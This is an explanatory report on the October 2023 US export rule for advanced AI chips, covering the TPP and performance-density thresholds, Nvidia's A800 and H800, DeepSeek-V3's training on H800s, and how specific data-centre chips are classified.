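# The October 2023 Revision of US Export Rules on Advanced Computing Chips

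## How US chip export controls work and what the 2022 rule covered

The United States limits exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these limits. BIS first controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China in a rule it released on 7 October 2022 (the 2022 rule). On 17 October 2023 it released a revision (the 2023 rule), which changed the technical test for a controlled chip and extended the controls to more than forty other countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The revision also created a 25-day notification procedure for less powerful chips.

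### Lists, licences and exceptions

Most US exports do not need a licence from BIS. Whether an item needs one depends first on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a technical description and one or more reasons for control. The reasons for control determine which destinations require a licence.

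AI chips fall under entry ECCN 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical goods. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip, so an exporter can't avoid the controls by building the chip into a server first. In its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused a request to exempt computers that contain only one such chip.

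A licence is permission for particular transactions. Other agencies review the applications alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in 2025. BIS announces in advance whether it will apply a presumption of denial, which means the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, or a presumption of approval, which means BIS needs a reason to refuse. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the 2022 rule, set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China.

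A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its written conditions ship without applying for a licence. Exporters must still report their use of an exception in their export filings, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023). The 25-day procedure of 2023, called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), is a licence exception.

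Some licence requirements depend on the buyer or the purpose as well as the product. End-use controls apply when the exporter knows that an item will serve a listed purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US interests, and sales to them need a licence. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it what exporters call an "is informed" letter. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022), a questioner noted that the chip designers Nvidia and AMD had publicly disclosed such letters weeks before the 2022 rule appeared, covering four of their chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, would not comment on whether BIS had sent them.

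The 2022 and 2023 rules are both interim final rules. Agencies often collect comments on a draft before making it law, but an interim final rule becomes law first and may be amended later in response to comments. BIS used this process in 2022 to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). Companies complained that they had too little time and too little say. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and hoard parts for supercomputers.

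The concern about hoarding is fair, but acting so quickly led to mistakes. BIS later agreed, for instance, that the 2022 rule had mistakenly placed a national-security control on some computer technology, which one commenter said created new requirements for every country except Canada. BIS still acts quickly. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), described a chip rule that BIS filed for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later.

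### Country groups and chips made in Taiwan

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups so that a rule can refer to many of them at once. Group D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, D:4 countries of missile-technology concern, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain friendly countries. Some countries are in both a D group and an A group, such as Israel (D:4 and A:6) and Cyprus (D:5 and A:6). Where the 2023 rule refers to the D groups, it excludes any country that is also in A:5 or A:6.

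The 2022 rule required licences for chips going to China, which it named directly instead of using the D groups. When BIS switched to the groups in 2023, it extended the requirement to 43 more countries, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some items made abroad. Without it, restrictions on destinations would achieve little. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and they can go from Taiwan to a buyer without passing through the US. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment and design software, so in practice the rule covers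 nearly every leading AI chip.

BIS describes the check as a series of questions, any of which can end it. Under the 2022 rule, the exporter of a chip made in Taiwan had to establish whether it was made with specified kinds of US technology, software or equipment, whether it met the description in 3A090, and whether it was going to China. If all three were true, the shipment needed a BIS licence, just as one from California would. A foreign product can also fall under US law because it contains more than a set share of US-origin content. If neither route applies, the product is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

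The reach of US law depends on foreign factories continuing to buy American tools. One commenter warned that broad use of the rule would push foreign manufacturers to stop using those tools, which would remove the legal basis for control. BIS declined to narrow the rule but promised to watch for signs of this.

### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly. Once the model is in use, the weights stay fixed and the chips only calculate outputs. Nearly all the computation in both cases is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers.

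How fast a chip does this depends on the bit length of the numbers, which is how many binary digits each one occupies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and on many AI chips halving the bit length doubles the number of operations per second. A figure for operations per second is therefore ambiguous unless the bit length is given. Multiplying the two removes most of the ambiguity. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800 trillion.

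The speed of training a large AI model depends on both how fast each chip calculates and how fast data moves between chips, which is called interconnect bandwidth. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip calculates nothing while it waits for data from its neighbours.

Memory matters more once the model is in use. A chatbot writes its answer a fragment at a time, and for each fragment the processor has to read through the model's weights again from the memory chips beside it. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory, often limits speed, and in those cases faster arithmetic would help very little.

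### The 2022 test

The 2022 rule measured arithmetic and links to other chips, and left memory out. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- **Arithmetic:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4800 or more.
- **Links to other chips:** its total transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, adding both directions together, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory that holds a model's weights while it runs, did not count.

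Under BIS's instructions for the calculation, if a chip could work at several bit lengths, the highest product counted. For speed, BIS used the theoretical maximum, which it took to be the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, which lets manufacturers advertise a higher speed, but BIS counted only the speed without that shortcut. The rule did not define AI. When asked what definition BIS had in mind, Kendler answered that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters.

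3A090 covered a chip only if it met both the arithmetic and the link-speed thresholds, so a chip with ten times the threshold in arithmetic remained outside it if its links ran at 599 GB/s. Kendler said that BIS drew the line narrowly because it wanted to cover only the most advanced chips in existence and to disrupt trade as little as possible. Requiring fast links also kept gaming cards out, since these combine fast arithmetic with slow connections to other chips. But a chip designer could still sell to China simply by slowing a chip's links, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

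The chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022. They covered China, including Hong Kong, and, from 17 January 2023, Macau, as BIS confirmed in its published answers to exporters. Separate anti-terrorism controls on the same chips applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

### From the 2022 rule to the 2023 rule

BIS received 43 responsive comments on the 2022 rule, which it sorted into 78 topics. One topic was the rule's arithmetic threshold, which counted "operations" without defining the word. The industry had no consistent definition either. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A chip that might score 2400 if that counts as one operation would score 4800, and meet the threshold, if it counts as two. BIS accepted the criticism and replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), which still multiplies by bit length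 but has stricter instructions for counting operations.

Another commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the text. In one reply, BIS said it was keeping the limit on transfer rate, but the new version of 3A090 drops that limit.

The 2023 rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October and took effect on 17 November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* announced it with two companion rules, one widening the controls on chipmaking equipment and the other adding 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

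As in 2022, BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its military, and it also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Advanced chips are used to train large AI models, which could help to design weapons, plan operations and recognise targets, so restricting the chips should limit these uses. One commenter objected that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that this may be true of some weapons, but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do need advanced chips. That reply supports controls on the most advanced chips, but it does not show how much they slow the Chinese military as a whole, which CSET called an open question in 2023.

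BIS named three problems that had become apparent in the 2022 rule's first year. Certain chips below the rule's limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Controlled chips could reach China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. And Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS cited "credible open source reporting" for the purchases by subsidiaries but didn't name a company or a shipment, so judging the size of the problem means looking at particular cases.

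BIS replaced the interconnect limit with thresholds for TPP and for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Nvidia's A800 and H800 show why BIS dropped the old limit, and Nvidia's data-centre chips from the H100 down to the L4 show how the new thresholds separate products. Nvidia then designed the H20, L20 and L2 to fit under those thresholds. The 25-day notification procedure applies to the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Sales to the Gulf tested the licence requirements for the added countries. Chinese companies' data centres abroad tested BIS's control on buyers whose head office or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, known as the headquarters test. Finally, BIS told foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to look harder at what their customers were ordering. The relevant cases involve Chinese chip designs sent to manufacturers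 such as TSMC.

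## The A800 and H800, and why the interconnect limit was dropped

Within about a month of the 2022 rule, Nvidia had a replacement chip, the A800, on sale in China. It confirmed this on 7 November 2022, after Chinese computer sellers had begun to advertise the chip. According to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), the A800 was the first reported case of a US company making an advanced processor to fit the new rule.

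The A800 is an A100 with slower links. An A100 exchanges data with other chips at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit in the 2022 rule, and Nvidia reduced this to 400 GB/s. The other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The limit counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs together, including its connection to the rest of its server. This reduced the room for a later 500 GB/s chip, which HotHardware had speculated about.

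Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported. If the slowdown had existed only in software, a buyer might have been able to reverse it. Production of the A800 began in the third quarter of 2022, so Nvidia had probably started work before BIS released the rule. The letter Nvidia had disclosed some weeks earlier would have given it a head start.

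In March 2023 Nvidia did the same to its newer chip, the H100. The H100's links run at 900 GB/s and those of the Chinese version, the H800, at 400 GB/s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At the time, Data Center Dynamics reported about 300 GB/s for the H800, and Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800. By October 2023 Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to Patel, Xie and colleagues in *Wafer Wars* (2023), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

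The A800 and H800 exceeded the 2022 rule's arithmetic threshold and avoided the controls only because their links were slow enough. 3A090 required both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by reducing either arithmetic speed or link speed. The H100's arithmetic speed was more than three times the threshold, so Nvidia would have had to give up most of that speed to get under it. Slowing the links hurt customers much less. BIS could have controlled any chip that met either condition, but that would have restricted gaming cards too.

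### When slow links hurt training

How much the slower links matter depends on how engineers divide the work of training, and they usually combine several methods.

The simplest way to split training across groups of chips is to give each group a full copy of the model and different examples to work on. After each round, the groups average their proposed changes to the weights, one number per weight, so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, each group has to send and receive about 200 gigabytes per round.

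Engineers can also split a single multiplication between chips, which is called tensor parallelism. The chips then have to combine their partial results in every layer of the model before any can continue, so this method needs the fastest links. Pipeline parallelism can use slower links. Each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip, but the later chips are idle until the first results reach them.

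A fourth method suits models in which some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. Each token, a fragment of text, goes through only a few experts. Engineers place the experts on different chips, so at each of these layers every token has to travel to its experts and back.

Chips in the same server, usually eight of them, exchange data over a fast connection that Nvidia calls NVLink. Data between servers goes over a network such as InfiniBand, which is much slower even with the best equipment. Nvidia slowed NVLink on the H800, so the chip is weakest at work that engineers keep inside one server, especially tensor parallelism.

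Suppose an H100 takes 100 milliseconds to complete one round of training and spends 10 of them idle, waiting for data over NVLink. On an H800 the same data takes 2.25 times as long (900 divided by 400), so the wait grows to 22.5 milliseconds and the round to 112.5. If the H100 waits for 20 of the 100 milliseconds, the H800's round takes 125 milliseconds.

Engineers can avoid much of this loss by having a chip calculate one thing while the data for another is in transit. The round then takes only as long as the slower activity. With 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of data transfer, perfect overlap shortens the H100's round to 80 milliseconds. The H800's transfer takes 45 milliseconds, so its round also takes 80. The slower links lengthen the round only when the transfer takes longer than the calculation.

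Perfect overlap is hard to achieve, though, because the chip needs other work that doesn't depend on the data it is waiting for, and handling the transfers uses some of its processing capacity.

### Estimates of the loss

Reuters reported in May 2023 that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks, and thought it could double some costs (*China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules*, 2023). In the calculation above, that delay corresponds to an H100 spending 8% to 24% of its time waiting for NVLink. An analyst in Shanghai told Reuters that AI companies seemed to regard the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". Patel and colleagues called performance in real AI applications nearly identical.

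However, when the A800 appeared, Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight called its slower links a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*.

These are all opinions or forecasts. Reuters published its estimates before Nvidia had begun to ship the H800 in large numbers. Tencent estimated that H800s would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, but that was relative to the systems it already had, so the figure doesn't show how much Tencent lost by not having H100s.

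Even the pessimistic end of the range looks tolerable for a large company, which could accept a 30% delay or buy about 30% more chips. A doubling of some costs would be harder to bear, but Reuters did not explain which costs the experts meant.

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It drew on public reporting, comments on the 2022 rule and intelligence. The bureau gave no figure and named no chip, but its conclusion fits the estimates for the H800 if "nearly comparable" allows for a loss of 10% or 20%.

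### DeepSeek's training run

Better evidence came in December 2024, when DeepSeek (2024) described how it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took just under two months. All stages together used 2.788 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training, not the earlier research and experiments, so it is far below the full cost of developing the model. DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

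DeepSeek-V3 relies heavily on experts, parts of the model that each process only some of the tokens. DeepSeek spread these experts over groups of eight servers, so tokens constantly had to cross the network, and it found that communication took about as long as calculation. If the chips had not done both at the same time, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's main answer was a scheduling method called DualPipe. Training runs each batch of examples forward through the model to produce an output, then works backward through the layers to find how each weight should change. DualPipe pairs forward work from one batch with backward work from another, splits both into calculation and communication steps, and schedules them so that one calculates while the other's data is in transit. DeepSeek reported that nearly all the communication took place during calculation as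 a result.

The method required DeepSeek to set aside 20 of each chip's processing units for communication and to keep two copies of the model's weights in memory. DualPipe needed the second copy because it feeds batches into the model from both ends. Later work showed that the copy was avoidable, and according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), engineers can remove the two-ended feeding without losing the benefit.

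DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data it had to move:

- It allowed each token to go to at most four servers. A token crossed the network once for each server and then used NVLink to reach the right chips inside it.
- It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of 16-bit ones.
- It saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast NVLink.

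The routing rule exploited the speed difference between the two kinds of link. DeepSeek gave NVLink's speed as 160 GB/s and the network's as 50 GB/s. (The 400 GB/s on the H800's specification counts both directions, and real transfers fall short of the maximum.) NVLink was 3.2 times as fast, so a token could reach an average of 3.2 experts in a server in the time it took to cross the network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the cut in NVLink speed as a challenge for demanding work, and adds that each server had eight fast network cards to compensate.

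The run shows that a skilled company could train a model close to the best of its time on chips that the 2022 rule allowed, which is close to decisive evidence against the 600 GB/s limit. The slower links may still have reduced performance, but measuring the loss would require a matching run on H100s. DeepSeek had to design its model and software around the hardware, and a company with weaker engineers might have lost much more performance. The run also used only 2,048 chips, so it provides little evidence about clusters many times that size.

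DualPipe is weaker evidence about the effect of the export controls than the decision to avoid tensor parallelism. DualPipe mainly hid traffic between servers, which ran over a network that Nvidia's changes to the H800 hadn't affected. A company with H100s and the same network would have had the same bottleneck and might well have wanted the same solution. The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is more closely tied to the H800's slower links between GPUs within a server.

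### Removing the limit

After deciding that the A800 and H800 were too capable, BIS removed link speed from 3A090 and left arithmetic performance as the main criterion, so changing a chip's links could no longer exempt it from control. If BIS had only lowered the link limit, Nvidia could have slowed the links again. The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4800, which puts them in the stricter tier. The change also affected Nvidia's competitors. Patel and colleagues listed Intel's Gaudi 2, which Intel had begun selling in China only that July, among the chips the new test blocked.

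The interconnect limit had served purposes that BIS now had to meet in other ways. To keep most gaming cards outside the controls, BIS excluded chips below 4800 TPP that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. It also added performance density as a criterion, because a buyer could otherwise combine many smaller chips, each below the main threshold, into an equally powerful system.

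BIS's explanation of the rule conflicts with the legally binding text on this point. When a commenter asked how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the rule's name for link speed, BIS replied under topic 21 that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But both tiers of 3A090 depend only on TPP and performance density, and the technical notes do not mention transfer rates. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft.

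A transfer-rate test remains in another entry, 3A991.p, which covers less sensitive chips. It applies to chips that either perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or have a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. But 3A991 carries only anti-terrorism controls, which don't create a general licence requirement for China, so it would not have stopped exports of the A800 or H800 there.

### The case for keeping a limit

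The A800 and H800 showed that a particular limit, set at 600 GB/s and tied to a second condition, had failed, but link speed could still be a useful criterion. Many commercial uses need only a few chips, and a much lower link limit could separate these uses from the training of the largest models, which an arithmetic threshold can't do. It might let US companies keep selling fast chips for small-scale work and give Chinese buyers less reason to switch to domestic suppliers.

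BIS asked for comments on this idea in the 2023 rule. It gave the example of a product containing up to 256 AI chips, with fast connections among them but no more than 1 GB/s to the outside in at least one direction. Each chip might use a cryptographic signature to prove to the others that it belonged to the set, with the secret keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. BIS would exempt such products from 3A090. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of the cost, the time needed and the likely demand.

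One gigabyte per second is a severe limit. The network cards for 256 chips in DeepSeek's cluster had a combined capacity of 12,800 GB/s. At 1 GB/s, the 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example would take more than three minutes per round, too long for any scheduling method to overlap fully with calculation. Engineers would have to let each set of chips train separately for long periods and combine the results only occasionally.

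But a single isolated set of 256 H800s could have completed DeepSeek-V3's main training stage, which took 2.664 million chip-hours, in about 14 months if it ran as efficiently as the full cluster. Faster chips would need less time. To prevent large training runs, BIS would therefore have to limit each set's total computing power as well as its connection to the outside. Limiting the connection would also do little to stop people from running finished models, since text takes up very little bandwidth. BIS's proposal was about training, but its reasons for the 2023 rule also included the military use of AI models.

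Enforcement is also a problem, because the buyer would have the hardware and perhaps a government's help in taking it apart. A single method of breaking the signatures might unlock every set of the same design.

The comment period closed on 18 December 2023. The 2023 version of 3A090 contains no exemption of this kind, and it is unclear what BIS did with any proposals it received. Bandwidth became part of the controls again in 2025, when the US government restricted Nvidia's H20, but as a reason to require a licence rather than to grant an exemption.

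### The end of sales

On the day BIS released the 2023 rule, Nvidia (2023) said in a securities filing that the new licence requirements would cover the A800 and H800, as well as the A100, H100, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, which left a month for deliveries. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of those for 2024 before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023). Orders worth up to $5 billion were at risk, according to the report.

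The government then shortened the deadline for Nvidia, telling the company on 23 October that the requirement applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4800 or more. Nvidia disclosed this the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2023), which US companies file to report significant events. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the notice covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The L40 and the RTX 4090 were not on that list.

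Reuters (2023) reported that Nvidia did not explain the change of date and that the Commerce Department declined to comment. The change was most likely meant to prevent stockpiling. BIS had rushed out the 2022 rule for the same reason, and a month's notice gave Chinese companies an incentive to take as many chips as Nvidia could deliver.

Nvidia said in the filing that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong (Fox Business, *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*). Its Chinese customers had fewer alternatives. In mid-November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, reportedly said the company would have to look for domestic substitutes for chips such as the H800 (Fortune, 2023). A week later, Nvidia warned that sales to China and the other affected destinations would "decline significantly" (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to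 destinations like China*). The new requirement stopped unlicensed shipments but did not remove the A800s and H800s already in China, which probably included the ones DeepSeek used.

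## From the H100 to the L4: how the new thresholds sort data-centre chips

The 2023 version of 3A090 classifies chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and no longer by link speed. An exporter can usually work out a chip's TPP from its data sheet with one multiplication, but calculating density also requires the area of the silicon. The entry applies to any integrated circuit with at least one digital processing unit, so the same calculations apply to graphics processors and custom AI chips.

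### Counting operations

In the technical notes to 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP for each processing unit on a chip as:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations the unit can perform, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because each computation, a multiplication followed by an addition, counts as two operations. Chipmakers normally count the same way in their data sheets, so the exporter only has to multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

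The labels are easy to get wrong. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of export controls based on hardware limits, multiplies 330.3 by 16 to get a TPP of 5,284.8 for an Nvidia chip. The result is right, but the paper mislabels the 330.3 as MacTOPS, for which the formula would give almost 10,570.

The bit length used to calculate TPP is that of the longest input to the multiplication, not that of the running total, which often has more bits. Patel and colleagues worried that on some readings Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card, would exceed the 4800 threshold, because it performs 320 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit total. It would do so only if the total's bit length counted (320 × 16 = 5,120). Under the technical notes, the card's 8-bit speed gives a TPP of 2,560 (320 × 8).

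As in 2022, TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length across all bit lengths, and speeds that depend on skipping zeros don't count. Nvidia's recent chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia's small L4 card reaches 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it skips zeros and half that when it doesn't. An exporter who used the larger number would get a TPP of 3,880 instead of 1,940.

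An exporter adds up the TPPs of all the processing units on an integrated circuit. US export regulations count several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package as a single "multichip" integrated circuit, so splitting a processor into dies doesn't lower its TPP. AMD's MI250X has two dies and performs 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,128. The MI210, which has one die of the same design, has a TPP of 2,896. Patel and colleagues therefore listed the MI250X among the chips the new test blocked, and the MI210 among those facing less strict requirements.

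However, 3A090 does not add up the performance of separate chips on the same circuit board. BIS told exporters to assess computers and boards by whether any chip in them meets the limits, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). For example, four dies with a TPP of 1,500 each form a chip with a TPP of 6,000 when combined in one package, which puts it in the stricter tier. If the same dies are packaged separately on one board, none of the four chips falls under 3A090.

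### Measuring the silicon

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. For this area, BIS counts the whole of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. In the usual non-planar transistor, the gate that switches the current on and off wraps around a thin raised fin of silicon, instead of lying flat on the silicon as in a planar transistor. This lets much smaller transistors work reliably. All leading AI chips use non-planar transistors.

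The definition of applicable area excludes planar silicon, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding a large die from an old production line to the package. Read literally, the definition gives a chip made entirely with planar transistors no applicable area, so its density would be undefined and only the 4800 threshold could apply. This hardly matters in practice, because a planar chip would struggle to reach even 1600.

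The die area used to calculate performance density includes any cache (fast memory built into the processor die) but not separate memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The most powerful AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Adding or removing these stacks does not change TPP or performance density.

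Exporters don't always know a chip's die area, since chipmakers tend to leave it out of ordinary data sheets. Export Compliance Daily reported that if companies using the 25-day notification procedure couldn't supply the density, BIS asked them to let the agency get it from the chip's designer or manufacturer. BIS expected to have the figure already in most cases.

### The two tiers

A chip falls into a tier if it meets both conditions in any one row:

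| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lighter) | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lighter) | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

If a chip fits both tiers, the stricter one applies. 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 1600, whatever its performance density. It also does not cover a chip that isn't meant for data centres, unless its TPP is 4800 or more.

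The stricter tier, 3A090.a, covers the most powerful data-centre chips. BIS described chips in the lighter tier, 3A090.b, as less powerful but still able to train large AI systems in the hands of "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". Selling a 3A090.a data-centre chip to a buyer in China requires a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse, while a 3A090.b data-centre chip can go through the 25-day procedure.

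The thresholds were the same in the January 2025 version, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated that June, still refers to 3A090.a.

### Nvidia's chips under the new test

The speeds below are the dense figures from Nvidia's data sheets, in trillions of operations per second. The die areas, in square millimetres, come from Nvidia's descriptions of each chip design.

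| Chip | Speed and bit length | TPP | Die area | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L40S | 733 at 8 bits | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | 3A090.a |
| A100, A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 362 at 8 bits | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| A30 | 165 at 16 bits | 2,640 | 826 | 3.2 | 3A090.b |
| A10 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 628 | 3.18 | None |
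| V100 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | None |
| L4 | 242.5 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |

The H100 figures are for the fastest version, which plugs into a server board with NVLink. The A100 exceeds the 4800 threshold by only 4%. The think tank IFP says the H100 exceeds the TPP thresholds by almost ten times, which fits the lowest threshold, 1600. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic as well as its links. This didn't lower its TPP, which is based on the highest product of speed and bit length, because the chip reaches that product with shorter numbers.

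The L40S was a less obvious target. According to Patel and colleagues, many people in Taiwan's chip supply chain had expected to ship it to China once the US banned the A800 and H800. The L40S uses the same die as the L40, but Nvidia rates its AI arithmetic at twice the speed, which puts the two chips in different tiers and explains why the government's notice to Nvidia of 23 October 2023 did not list the L40.

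The L4 has the lowest TPP of the eight chips, yet it falls in the stricter tier with the H100. It is a small, low-power card, mainly for running finished models and processing video. The A30 has a 36% higher TPP but falls in the less strict tier, because its processing power is spread over a chip nearly three times as large. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule covered the L4 and thought the chip was well below anything that even hardliners on China wanted to restrict.

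The A10 falls just outside the lighter tier. With a TPP of 2,000, it would be included if its die were 625 square millimetres or smaller, but its die is about 628. A half-percent difference in a measurement that many exporters don't have is a fragile basis for deciding whether a sale needs BIS's attention.

### Many small chips in place of one large one

Without the density threshold, a Chinese company that wanted a chip with a TPP of 6,000 could instead buy three with a TPP of 2,000 each. If the small chips were as efficient as the large one, together they would need about as much silicon, and the company would lose little except the cost of some extra boards and connections.

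Density measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per square millimetre. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the stricter tier. On 500 square millimetres, the density is 4.0 and the chip falls in the lighter tier. On 800, it is 2.5 and 3A090 doesn't apply. A buyer could still combine three of the 800-square-millimetre chips, but they would take up 2,400 square millimetres of silicon to match three of the densest chips, which take up 900. The substitute would therefore be more expensive and probably use more power.

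The reasoning holds for peak arithmetic, since slightly more than eight L4s match the TPP of one H100. But the L4 has no NVLink and has to exchange data over the server's ordinary internal connections. Eight of them would make a poor training system, because slow links would hurt them even more than they hurt the H800. The new thresholds nevertheless treat an L4's arithmetic as if it were as easy to combine as any other chip's. This objection is weaker for running models that fit on one card, since each L4 can then answer different users without exchanging much data with the others.

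The thresholds also leave a gap for small, dense chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 on 200 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, higher than the A100's, but is outside 3A090 because its TPP is below 1600. Four such chips together exceed the 4800 threshold, and eleven exceed the TPP of an H100. Without a floor, BIS would end up controlling processors for phones and cars. The smaller the chips, the more of a system's cost and time goes into connecting them, so combining chips below the 1600 floor is the least attractive version of the workaround.

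### Older chips and larger dies

Performance density has risen quickly because the arithmetic units have shrunk and improved while dies have stayed about the same size. The dies of Nvidia's V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) all measure between 814 and 826 square millimetres, but their performance densities are 2.5, 6.0 and 19.4. Del Sozzo and colleagues applied the thresholds to a dataset of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and found that they cover none of the chips released before 2019 and most of those released since 2020.

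An old chip like the V100 falls outside the controls, as it should, because it does less arithmetic for the same silicon and power. A determined buyer can still assemble a great deal of computing power from V100s, at a higher cost. But a chip's age doesn't reliably show whether it is controlled. Huawei's Ascend 910, a Chinese AI chip from 2019, performs 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 4,096, below the main threshold. Its processor die is only about 456 square millimetres, and its density is about 6.6 even when the second, smaller logic die in the package is counted. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the chip already exceeded the new limits, so a Chinese-made successor would beat anything Nvidia could legally sell in China.

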